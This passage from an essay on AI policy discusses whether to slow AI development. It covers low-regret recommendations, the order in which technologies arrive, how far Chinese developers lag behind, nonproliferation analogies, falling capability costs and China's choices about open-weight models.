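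*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes to avoid capture by limiting what the government does first. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. They would accept only measures that target serious and irreversible harms, hardly slow the use of existing AI, and are cheap or useful even if the danger never comes. The measures also must not put careful developers and countries at a disadvantage or create an authority that others could easily misuse. Their recommendations include more transparency and research into verification, which would prepare a government to slow AI later without committing it to do so.

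### Will somebody build it anyway?

Rules could do some good even if every possible technology will eventually be built. Opponents of restraint often say that what can be built will be built, and in the long run this may well be true. Bostrom points out that the order in which technologies arrive would still matter. A model that can design a virus would do less damage if it arrived after fast vaccine production and good disease monitoring.

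The claim that somebody else will build it soon needs separate evidence. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans' work. It compares them to a cyclist who saves effort by riding behind the leader. If the lag in the earlier example grew from four months to 13, defenders who needed ten months would finish in time. This is an extreme case, since no likely law would cut followers off completely, but it shows that how soon others build it depends partly on what the leaders do.

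Even if the spread of AI cannot be stopped, it doesn't follow that anyone will be able to build it. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and Bostrom notes that no terrorist group is believed ever to have had one. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that a treaty won't restrain AI because one didn't stop nuclear weapons from spreading, but even a broken ban can keep a technology rarer. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* makes this point about the ban on biological weapons, under which scientists who worked on them could not admit it.

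AI will probably spread further than nuclear weapons have, because the cost of building a given capability falls so quickly. If a capability costs $1 billion to build and the cost falls threefold a year, it reaches $1 million after about six years. If the cost falls tenfold a year, it takes three years. Those years are useful for biological defence, but the delay lasts only if nobody publishes or leaks the weights.

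China's decisions about open weights will therefore matter a lot. In July 2026, Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* predicted that Chinese companies would soon stop publishing their most capable models, because open models with advanced hacking skills would endanger China too. It cited a Reuters report that the government was considering restrictions. But GLM-5.3, which produced the Firefox attacks, is a Chinese open-weight model.
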